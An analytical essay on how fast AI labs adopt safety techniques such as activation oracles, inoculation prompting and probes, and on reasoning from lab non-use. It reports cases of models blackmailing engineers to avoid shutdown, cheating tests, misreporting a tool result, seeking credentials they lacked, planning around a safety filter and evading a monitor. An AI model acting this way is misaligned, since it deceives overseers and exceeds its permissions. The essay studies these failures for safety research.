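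### Describing a model's internal activity in words

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. These can hold information that never appears in the model's answer, but people can't read them directly. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes some of these activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English.

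Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, described the method in December 2025. They run the model they want to study on some text and record its activations from one layer. They then give the oracle a question, along with a placeholder for each recorded activation. While the oracle processes the placeholder, they add the recorded activation to the oracle's own:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

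Here *h* is the oracle's own activation, *v* is the recorded one, and the bars stand for length. The formula scales the addition to the size of *h*, so activations from different sources don't need separate adjustments.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will be used to study and is trained on about a million examples. Some are questions about a model's hidden instructions, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle has to guess the words just before or after the recorded ones. This training took 10 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. Ninety chip-hours is about 1/31,000 of what DeepSeek-V3's training took.

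Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. One group of models gave clues to a secret word without ever saying it. With no special preparation for the task, the oracle named the word only 21 per cent of the time, but the best earlier tool for reading activations managed 4 per cent. The best oracles matched or beat every rival method on three of four such tasks.

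By February 2026 Anthropic was using activation oracles to investigate its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a case in which a software tool returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Another technique showed that the model was drawing on the right answer, which it had worked out earlier, and this suggested an innocent mistake. But the oracle, applied to the words just after the false report, described the model as about to complete a deceptive response. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive, but afterwards recognised its report as misleading.

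The tool appeared again in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, and the model searched the computer's memory for login credentials it didn't have. The oracle's descriptions suggested that the model knew this was risky, but gave no clear sign that it thought the action was wrong. In another episode, the model planned a way around a safety filter that had blocked it. Other tools picked up signs of secrecy and rule-breaking, while the oracle's descriptions suggested that the model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic used both results to work out what had happened.

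The adoption lag was under two months, counted from the December paper. But four of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic, and the team had tested the method on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's closed models, so Anthropic knew of the idea and had tried it before the paper was public. The paper also builds on LatentQA, a method from 2024, and the lag counted from LatentQA was more than a year.

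Anthropic also changed the method so that its oracles write an open-ended description of each activation instead of answering a researcher's questions. By April the company was calling them "activation verbalizers" to mark the difference. As with Shampoo and Muon, the length of the lag depends on whether one counts the principle or a particular version of it.

The method was adopted quickly but was not well understood. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) explains that oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, without detecting anything hidden. It also finds problems with two of the three kinds of training data. Anthropic warns that its verbalizers may invent details, and it gives weight to a concept only when it comes up repeatedly.

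A lab can risk using a doubtful diagnostic tool because staff can ignore its output, so the fact that a lab uses one is weaker evidence that it is good. Suppose a lab visibly uses 70 per cent of good diagnostic tools and 30 per cent of poor ones. Seeing such a tool in use then multiplies the odds that it is good by only 2.3, compared with about 23 for the middling idea.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

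The second quick adoption began in February 2025, when Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment. Datasets of bad medical advice or risky financial advice can have the same effect. Karvonen and colleagues note that such data sometimes leads models to recommend self-harm or say they want to take over the world.

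This matters to labs because their training can reward bad behaviour by accident. If a model can pass a programming test by cheating, training will reward the cheating, and the model may learn bad behaviour that goes beyond cheating on tests.

Two teams published a remedy in October 2025 that both called inoculation prompting. They add a sentence to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each programming exercise comes with an instruction to write code that works only on the tests. When the instruction is removed after training, the model mostly writes code that solves the exercise.

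The usual explanation is that training changes a model only as much as it has to. Suppose the scoring system favours a model that cheats 80 per cent of the time, and the model starts out at 5 per cent. Training will raise the rate by 75 percentage points, and the new habit will carry over into ordinary use. If an instruction to cheat already brings the model to 78 per cent, training has only 2 points left to add. These numbers are invented, but Wichers and colleagues give a mathematical sketch of the same reasoning. It implies that a developer can compare many candidate instructions with little compute, by checking how strongly each one brings out the behaviour before training.

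The experiments mostly support this. In four settings, the method reduced the bad behaviour without much loss of the skill the researchers wanted to teach. But it works only against behaviour the developer has anticipated. It also made some models more willing to follow harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened the reduction in bad behaviour.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues got similar results in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, but they also found that models that behaved well by default misbehaved again when told "You are evil". The models did so to some degree even when told that they write insecure code (reported in an appendix). A sceptic could reasonably worry that a more capable model, rewarded for cheating throughout a very long training run, would keep cheating once it no longer had permission.

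Anthropic used the method anyway. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) cites both papers and refers to "an inoculation prompt we used", which encouraged the model to score as highly as possible on objective grading. The remark comes in a discussion of reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues had tested the method only on training from examples.

The dates suggest that Anthropic started before the papers came out. The UK's AI Security Institute began testing an early version of Opus 4.5 on 13 November, four weeks after Wichers and colleagues announced their results. Four weeks is very little time to read about a method, test it and train a leading model with it. The lead researchers were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and two of their co-authors worked at the company.

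By the end of 2025, one of the leading AI labs was improving a model's behaviour by telling it to cheat. An outsider who suggested this that summer would have sounded confused, and a critic could have objected that no lab was known to do it.

### A gap that nobody had noticed

Both methods took some inventing, but another of Anthropic's improvements was so simple that almost anyone could have suggested it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced a failure it had found in its Claude 4 models in 2025. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

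At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training in harmless behaviour used ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail scenarios, it could use tools, for instance to send an email. One fix was to add tool descriptions to the existing training conversations. Misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for what the user was asking.

Anthropic cared about safety and could easily have made this change earlier. It didn't, apparently because the old training had worked well enough for models used mostly for chat, and nobody had yet run the test that revealed the gap. If an outsider had proposed the change in 2024, its absence from Anthropic's training would have been no evidence of whether it worked.

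The same case also shows how a lab can adopt the worse of two methods. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on scenarios much like those in the test. Examples of a model declining to misbehave cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples in which the model also explained its values cut it to about 3 per cent. The researchers then tried quite different training data: conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the data.

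Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the training would have looked like a complete success. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, so outside replication would be welcome. Still, its admission that one of its methods generalised badly makes the account more believable.

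### Probes, and defences that rivals already run

Some safety tools use so little compute that they can run all the time. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a model's activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total is high enough. To find the weights, a developer needs examples of both the behaviour it wants to catch and harmless behaviour.

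The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an activation of 10,000 numbers, the probe takes about 20,000 arithmetic operations per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion, so the probe adds about one part in ten million. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a web page summarising that model's release, Anthropic introduced six probes with the model to detect misuse of its cybersecurity skills.

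More elaborate tools require more human work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. Anthropic picked features related to deception and similar concerns, and flagged training episodes in which one of them was unusually active. Another model then sorted the flagged episodes and discarded the innocent ones, such as fiction about deception, before people read the most worrying. This process found several real problems, but a company can't have people check every customer's conversation this way. A probe that produces a single score is much easier to fit into a product.

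Some AI labs still lack working versions of inexpensive defences. FAR.AI, a research organisation, compared the safeguards of four frontier models under the same conditions for its AI Security Leaderboard (July 2026), and found that only two models' safeguards held. FAR.AI's minimal standard contains only defences that other leading developers already run, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that nobody has shown them to be practical.

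The non-use argument gives no clear answer here. Someone who looked only at the companies that lacked a defence might conclude that it doesn't work, while someone who looked at the others would conclude that it does. The second conclusion has better support, because use by a competent lab is usually stronger evidence than non-use. But four models are a small sample, and the result doesn't show how many companies adopted each defence, because a company may have one that works badly.

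Improvements in capability probably spread more evenly than safety methods once they are public, because inefficient training raises a lab's computing costs every month, while weak safeguards may have no consequences for it until something goes wrong.

### What companies have reason to study

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at how incentives shape the labs' research. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them by approach. They then asked whether each approach would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table shows eight of their eleven categories.

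| Approach | Papers | A company's reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help meet rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows companies to sell AI for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Safety by design | 2 | Pays off late, if at all, and may produce weaker models |
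| Building misbehaving models to study | 1 | May alarm the public or increase legal liability |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | It is hard to say whose fault a failure is |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | Brings little publicity, but no strong reason against it |

Human feedback is the most widely used of these methods because it has commercial value: researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use. When a safety idea is also a capability idea, the argument that labs would already use it if it were good applies almost as strongly as it does to other capability ideas.

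The low counts are less informative than they look. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, and companies often have reasons not to publish safety work. Publishing might help a competitor or an attacker, or the researchers might not want to spend weeks writing the work up. The search also missed relevant research that DeepMind had published on interacting AI systems, for reasons such as the first author working elsewhere or the title lacking the right words. Faulty code had also left relevant papers out of the first version of the study. An outsider who finds no sign of an idea has usually searched much less carefully than Delaney and colleagues did.

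Delaney and colleagues made predictions that later events can test. Their best prediction concerned control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm. They expected companies to take this up if outside researchers showed it was promising. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 includes a test in which the model tries to carry out a harmful side task undetected by a second model. Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time, even though the second model could read its reasoning. Anthropic has also begun to monitor most of its staff's use of its most capable AI agents.

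Delaney and colleagues' prediction about research on models deliberately made to misbehave has been less accurate. They expected companies to keep finding this research unattractive, though they allowed that Anthropic might pursue it anyway. It has since become fairly common at Anthropic. The main tests in the activation oracle paper, which has four Anthropic authors, used models that researchers had trained to keep secrets or give bad advice. A company needs models with known hidden behaviour to test its tools for finding such behaviour, and this practical use may have outweighed the risk of bad publicity.

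The third neglected area, safety by design, would replace today's methods with ones that offer stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs. Incentives matter most here, because no company can adopt such an approach without rebuilding its product. The fact that labs don't use it is therefore very weak evidence that it couldn't work.

### A list of measures worth their cost

In *What AI companies should do*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, lists what he thinks a responsible company should do even if its rivals don't. He concedes that some of the measures are demanding but calls them "cheap and important enough" to take alone, meaning cheap for the safety gained. He wants companies to be able to switch quickly to extreme security for their models. His example of an acceptable maximum burden once they switch is $10 billion, another $10 billion a year and a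 75 per cent slowdown in research.

Anthropic has since done much of what is on the list, especially the testing and reporting. It tests models for dangerous abilities before release and publishes the results. It also tests whether models can evade monitoring. The list also includes written cases about each model's risks, checked by outside auditors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a detailed argument about the danger of sabotage by the company's own models, and METR has reviewed the company's risk reports.

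A lab can adopt a safety measure but leave too little time for it to be useful. Before releasing Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Anthropic gave early versions to two outside groups. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days for its tests. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models are pursuing hidden goals, received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January. The model often said it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo decided it would need much more time for useful experiments and gave no formal assessment. Someone checking only whether Anthropic uses outside testers would answer yes, even though these testers could conclude little in the time they had.

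Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies have adopted other items on the list. For example, a company that could switch to extreme security within three months would have little reason to publish the details.

Buck Shlegeris would expect this pattern. He thinks companies will mostly accept only safety measures that involve little expense or delay, and that researchers put too much effort into plans that assume companies will do more. Few people say this openly. Employees would make their company look reckless if they described how little delay it would tolerate, and outsiders worry that if they ask only for easy measures, companies will never consider more demanding ones.

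At least one AI lab has delayed its own training to improve safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built better monitoring. That is a real sacrifice for a company racing to improve its models. But the pause was temporary, and most of the training has resumed, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a large permanent sacrifice.

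### Costs and measures that outsiders miss

Labs can fairly reply that outsiders underestimate what a simple measure involves. When Anthropic added monitoring to its training, it had to modify a similar classifier from its cybersecurity evaluations, which an outsider might have assumed it could switch on everywhere. If a classifier affects a model's rewards, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour, as happened when Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning. Some of Anthropic's riskiest training was still on hold because it needed a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

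Inoculation prompting also requires work that is easy to overlook. Adding a sentence to the training prompts takes almost no effort, but somebody has to check that it hasn't made the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

Labs may also use measures they don't talk about. Stein-Perlman points out that some control methods work better if nobody knows they exist, and defences against attackers work better if the details are secret. Sometimes a company says little about a method it uses. Anthropic's remark about its inoculation prompt is on page 112 of a report of more than 150 pages, in a list of miscellaneous observations. Its system cards from February and April 2026 both leave the explanation of how it trains its activation verbalizers to a later publication. An outsider who didn't read these documents closely could easily believe that no lab used either method.

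A company may have good reason to keep a safety measure secret, but it can also use secrecy as an excuse. When a company says nothing about a measure, the public can't tell whether it is protecting the measure or doesn't have it.

### What the quickly adopted methods share

Activation oracles, inoculation prompting and probes all take few resources to try, don't make the product noticeably worse, and mostly don't interfere with other people's work. An oracle examines activations after the fact, a probe reads numbers that the model has already computed, and inoculation adds a sentence to the training prompts. This fits what Rohin said about Google, where reviewing an AI system's actions afterwards was the one measure that seemed easy to introduce.

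They also answered questions the lab was already asking. Anthropic could measure how often its models cheated or blackmailed someone, so it could see when a remedy helped. A method that guards against a danger no current model shows would be much harder to test, and even a sympathetic manager might not know whether it had worked.

Personal connections may matter just as much. Anthropic employees helped write the papers on activation oracles and inoculation prompting. Samuel Marks of Anthropic supervised the work on activation oracles jointly with Owain Evans of Truthful AI, an outside research group, and also worked on inoculation prompting with Wichers and colleagues. So neither method depended on a busy engineer coming across it. A method that was equally easy to adopt, but came from someone with no connections at a lab, might have gone unused for much longer, though these cases don't show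 how long.

Like the histories of neglected methods, these examples are a biased sample, because the methods in them are well known partly because labs adopted them. Nobody has compiled a list of easy-to-adopt safety ideas from 2024 and checked how many of them labs now use. The examples also come almost entirely from Anthropic, which publishes unusually long safety reports. Muon's use can be traced at several companies, but it is unclear how many labs besides Anthropic use inoculation prompting.

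The Bayes factor formula gives a rough estimate of how much non-use counts against a safety idea with all these advantages. Suppose a lab has certainly heard of the idea, because its own staff helped develop it. Suppose also that the idea has a 90 per cent chance of a proper test, a 70 per cent chance that the lab then recognises the benefit, and an 80 per cent chance of adoption after that. If outsiders learn of 60 per cent of such adoptions, non-use gives a factor of 1.4 against the idea and lowers its chance of being good from 20 to 15 per cent. If they learn of 90 per cent, the factor is 1.8, the same as for the middling idea.

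## Where the argument misleads decisions about safety research

People use the non-use argument to decide which safety ideas to test, whether labs need help adopting them, whether publishing them could do harm, and how soon advanced AI will arrive. A Bayes factor of 1.4 or 1.8 should rarely settle any of these questions.

### Testing a neglected idea

A funder with 300 proposals and money for ten has good reason to find the argument useful. A rough filter is better than none when most ideas fail, and checking whether labs seem to use an idea takes only a few minutes.

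How much the filter helps depends on the cost of a test. A test is worth running when the idea's chance of success exceeds the test's cost divided by the value of a success. Non-use lowers the middling idea's chance from 20 to 12 per cent, so it changes the decision only if that ratio lies between 0.12 and 0.20.

Suppose a test of an idea costs $15,000, and learning that labs don't use the idea lowers its estimated chance of success from 20% to 12%. If a success would be worth $300,000, the test needs only a 5% chance of success to break even, so it is worth running at either estimate. If a success would be worth $50,000, the test needs a 30% chance, so it isn't worth running at either estimate. The argument changes the decision if a success would be worth about $100,000, because the expected benefit falls from $20,000 to $12,000, which is less than the test costs.

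Such cases are probably uncommon, because the ratio varies greatly between ideas. If the ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.001 and 1 on a logarithmic scale, the argument changes the decision about 7 per cent of the time. This rises to about 19 per cent for the easy win, whose chance drops to 5.5 per cent. The argument never changes the decision for the costly safety idea, because that idea's chance stays at 20 per cent.

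Rejecting an idea because labs don't use it can also lose more money than ignoring their non-use. If the expected benefit of testing the $100,000 idea is $12,000, someone who ignores non-use might pay up to $20,000 for the test and so lose up to $8,000. Treating non-use as a refutation would mean turning down even a test that costs almost nothing, and losing nearly $12,000.

The funder's position is a bit different because the proposals compete for the same money. If two cost the same and would be equally valuable, it makes sense to prefer the one labs have had less opportunity to adopt. But if one would be ten times as valuable as the other, a factor of 1.8 won't change which one ranks higher.

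Some safety ideas are now very cheap to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and tried again after seeing the score. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. At that price, even an idea with a 2 per cent chance of success is worth testing if a success would be worth more than about $50,000.

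### The opposite mistake

Outsiders who reject the non-use argument can easily forget how often ideas fail. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, all of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten problems. The ideas covered seven of the problems, and on three of them no researcher's idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. To score above zero, an idea had to improve the model's results on every safety test for its problem, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Even with such strict scoring, these are poor results for experienced people working on familiar problems.

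Thirty runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. When a problem already has good tests, an outsider's idea may therefore add little even if it works, because agents could easily find one just as good. That is a better reason to pass over an idea than the fact that labs don't use it.

Outsiders may also be unable to test an idea on models as large as those used in production. Anthropic took the most effective method from an earlier project with automated researchers and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but found no statistically significant improvement. According to The Decoder, the original experiments used models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and the gain on Sonnet 4 was only half a point. Anthropic had tried only one simple way of scoring the production model, so a different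 version might have worked.

Other methods have transferred better. The best ones in the study by Chen and colleagues still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had trained. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude tried more than 50 fixes in 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best fix used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the model's safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic calls this fix roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure. The production procedure may do useful things that the tests didn't measure, but a lab that assumed it would already be using any good fix would not have looked for this more efficient one.

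The decision rule can take scale into account. The middling idea's 12 per cent is its chance of working in a full-size model, which a small experiment can't establish. If a lab would follow up a good small result with the larger test only half the time, the most it is worth spending on the small experiment falls from 12 to 6 per cent of the value of a success.

### Leaving adoption to the labs

A researcher who expects labs to pick up any good safety idea can work on the science and leave adoption to them. This approach makes the most sense when safety also improves the product. An alignment tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a model behave well. AE Studio, a software company that also does safety research, argues in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that this tax can be negative. Its main example is training on human feedback, which labs adopted widely because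 it also improved their products. AE Studio doubts that this method will keep working as models become more powerful.

Supporters of this view compare safety research with solar power, which cost $100 a watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. But solar power became cheap only after decades of research and government support. The comparison therefore supports funding neglected safety methods until they pay for themselves, rather than assuming that labs will develop them unaided. AE Studio itself wants governments to fund such work.

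Training on human feedback is also an unrepresentative example, since it became well known because it was profitable. It is weak evidence about whether labs would adopt methods that protect against problems customers never see, such as a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris starts from the opposite assumption, that the company may barely care. He imagines ten concerned employees there and concludes that outsiders should do "exportable" research, which those employees could put into use while keeping most of the complexity within their own team. He suggests that if a reckless company is in the lead, more careful companies should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader could import over reducing the risks from their own models.

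Labs can adopt more demanding safety methods when political support is stronger. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four scenarios for how much time safety work might get: ten years through strong international cooperation (Plan A), one to three years secured by the US government (Plan B), two to nine months if a leading company uses its own lead for safety work (Plan C), and only the efforts of a small team inside an unwilling company (Plan D). A method that takes five years would fit only Plan A. Labs racing one another today would not use it however good it was, and they would probably not adopt it later unless governments gave them the time.

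The two views overlap a good deal. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay proposed safety measures that improve the main product, for instance by catching jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. AE Studio would presumably welcome these, and a reluctant company might well accept them. The disagreement matters for methods that cost something and bring in no money. Somebody has to make those methods cheaper, persuade a lab to accept the cost, or get a government to require them. A researcher who assumes good ideas spread by themselves won't do any of this.

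### Will AI researchers take up what their leaders ignore?

Labs may soon leave much of their research to AI agents, which might take up good ideas that people had neglected. Safety researchers disagree about how much to expect from this. Some argue that lab leaders will decide what the agents work on, so a direction the leaders don't respect will stay neglected no matter how many agents the labs have. On this view, researchers who want agents to continue their work should build credibility with the labs now.

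Others reply that lab leaders will matter much less than this. They argue that no lab stays ahead for long, and that outsiders can direct the agents themselves as long as one company sells access to a strong model. Sceptics answer that labs have far more chips, and might stop selling their best models once these became too dangerous or too valuable to share. If AI progress sped up enough, a model 90 days behind the best could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

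The evidence so far favours the optimists for research that is cheap and easy to score. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked on openly available models, at a price many outsiders could afford. They also began each project by surveying the published literature, so an idea could reach them through a paper without a lab leader's approval.

People chose the ten problems and the tests, and the agents then worked to raise the scores. An agent with this job has no reason to pursue a safety direction that has no test. An outsider who wants agents to pursue such a direction might do more good by building the test than by proposing another method.

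Research that needs a lot of computing power is more likely to depend on the leading labs. Epoch AI reports that the top labs don't use a lot of the world's AI computing power, which leaves some room for others, but it expects they may capture a much larger share within a few years. An outsider who plans to rent thousands of chips for a neglected safety project in 2029 risks not being able to get them.

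### "The labs already know"

Some safety research could also make models more capable. A better understanding of how a model reasons, for example, might help developers both check its honesty and train a stronger one. An author who worries about this may decide to publish anyway, reasoning that the labs already know the idea.

The arguments for publishing are serious. Safety researchers make faster progress when they share results, and a result that one author holds back may be what someone else needs. If an idea is a simple change to public methods, many people have probably thought of it. Some argue that AI progress comes from better hardware and very many small improvements, so a single paper makes almost no difference. Others think researchers are too afraid of doing harm and should ask only whether their work makes AI safer overall.

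People on the other side reply that more time to prepare is itself a safety benefit, so a paper that shortens that time does real harm. They think it quite possible that some modest change to public methods would produce a large gain and that a given lab hasn't noticed it, even if the author isn't the only person who has. If anyone building advanced AI would eventually need an idea, some of them keep it to themselves until someone else publishes it, and then build on it openly.

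Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains they could reconstruct to two changes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress consists of many small improvements. A typical paper may still make only a small improvement, but the author has to decide about a particular paper. Waiting also delays any safety work that depends on the idea, though an author can sometimes avoid most of this delay by sharing the idea privately with a few safety researchers.

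If nobody seems to use a good idea, that is evidence that the labs don't know it works. Suppose there are 1,000 good ideas with the middling idea's probabilities, and treat the labs as one for simplicity. The labs will have heard of, tested and recognised 576 of them, and will visibly use 467. Of the 533 that nobody seems to use, the labs know that 109 work, or about 21 per cent. So the author of a good idea should think there is a 58 per cent chance that the labs know it works before checking for use, and a 21 per cent chance if nobody seems to use it.

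Secrecy weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. If outsiders learn of only half the adoptions, the chance falls to 43 per cent. An author who believes that the idea works, that labs promptly use what works, and that no lab uses this idea should conclude that the labs don't know about it.

Suppose publishing an idea would do three times as much harm as good if no lab knew it, and the same good and no harm if they all did. Publishing is then worthwhile only if the chance that they know is above two-thirds, and neither 21 nor 43 per cent is close to that. The author needs evidence that the labs actually know the idea, such as a paper, a patent, published code or a reliable account from an employee. That evidence has to cover every lab that could benefit, because even a leading lab can be wrong about what its rivals know, as OpenAI reportedly discovered with its reasoning models.

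The author should also consider how soon the labs would find the idea without help. If several of them are likely to find it within a month, a paper brings the harm forward by only a month, which may be acceptable for useful safety work. But this prediction about what the labs will discover needs its own evidence.

### Reading a deadline from company spending

Researchers also choose projects according to how soon they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Some have tried to estimate this from what companies spend. Around 2020, Kokotajlo wanted to test one such argument, that AGI probably wasn't close because big corporations weren't putting half their research budgets into it. Kokotajlo didn't give the argument much weight.

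A commenter asked what would make corporations good at predicting AGI. A trader who predicts prices well gains influence over them, but someone who predicts AGI well doesn't gain control of Google's budget. The commenter also asked why, if companies were good forecasters, they didn't share the worry that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Companies could also have expected AGI soon and still held back, perhaps because they thought a government would nationalise it or rivals would copy it.

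Their spending has since changed greatly. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which now goes largely on data centres and chips.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the five companies | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
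| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |

The telecommunications boom peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s. According to S&P Global (2026), the same five companies' share of capital spending by S&P 500 companies rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 30 per cent in 2025.

They are also using up the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by about 23 per cent, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in.

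Someone who was convinced in 2020 that low spending meant AGI was far off should now think AGI is closer, because if low spending is evidence against AGI being near, high spending must be evidence for it. But high spending can be weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of high spending if AGI is near, and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't, because ordinary AI products can also justify a lot of data centres. Low spending is then five times as likely if AGI is far off than if it is near, while high spending is only 1.8 times as likely if AGI is near than if it is far off.

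The 90 per cent figure depends on companies being able to see AGI coming. If they can't, and the figure is 55 per cent, low spending has a factor of only 1.1. The companies' record suggests they are not especially far-sighted. The five spent slightly less in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, than in 2022, and by 2026 they were planning to spend five times as much. Anyone forecasting from their 2023 budgets would have missed the largest investment boom in the industry's history.

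*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives several reasons to be careful with today's spending figures. The companies that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions about AGI, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their predictions. They may also spend because they fear falling behind a rival, or because they have a lot of money and few other investments look as attractive.

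The spending also makes sense without AGI. Wachter and Wachter calculate that it would be justified if AI made that part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive, which alone would add around 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. Some of their scenarios add up to 58 percentage points, but today's investment doesn't show which scenario the companies expect.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe an economic model in which the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 65 times what the five companies spent. Under Kokotajlo's original argument, this gap would be a sign that full automation is far away. Potlogea and Ho think it is some evidence that the world is investing too little, though they admit that investors may know something the model leaves out. When the model also included uncertainty for investors and AI companies' inability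 to capture all the benefits of their research, the best amount to invest fell from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, which still left most of the gap unexplained.

Market prices are also hard to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 major model releases and found that long-term US bond yields fell around those releases and stayed lower for weeks. They think investors may be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously. In Wachter and Wachter's model, however, the prospect of an AI boom slightly raises the interest rate on safe investments. Economists disagree about whether AGI should raise or lower interest rates, so those rates are a poor basis for a safety researcher's deadlines.

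A researcher may not need a single date for AGI. Safety plans differ so much in usefulness that the best choice may be one that would help only if AGI comes unusually early or unusually late.

### Questions to ask about a particular idea

For any of these decisions, it helps to replace "the labs would already be using it" with questions about the idea itself:

- **Whose goals does it serve?** Non-use counts for more if the idea would bring in customers or cut a lab's costs than if most of the benefit goes to other people.
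- **How long has it been feasible?** Labs have had no time to adopt something that became possible last month, and a test from three years ago may no longer apply.
- **Who could have tested it?** Non-use counts for more if any engineer could have than if the test needs two kinds of specialist who rarely meet.
- **At what scale does it have to work?** If it helps only in very large models, few people could have tested it, and a small experiment won't settle the matter.
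- **Would outsiders see it in use?** If a lab could use the idea for years without anyone outside knowing, the apparent lack of use is almost no evidence.
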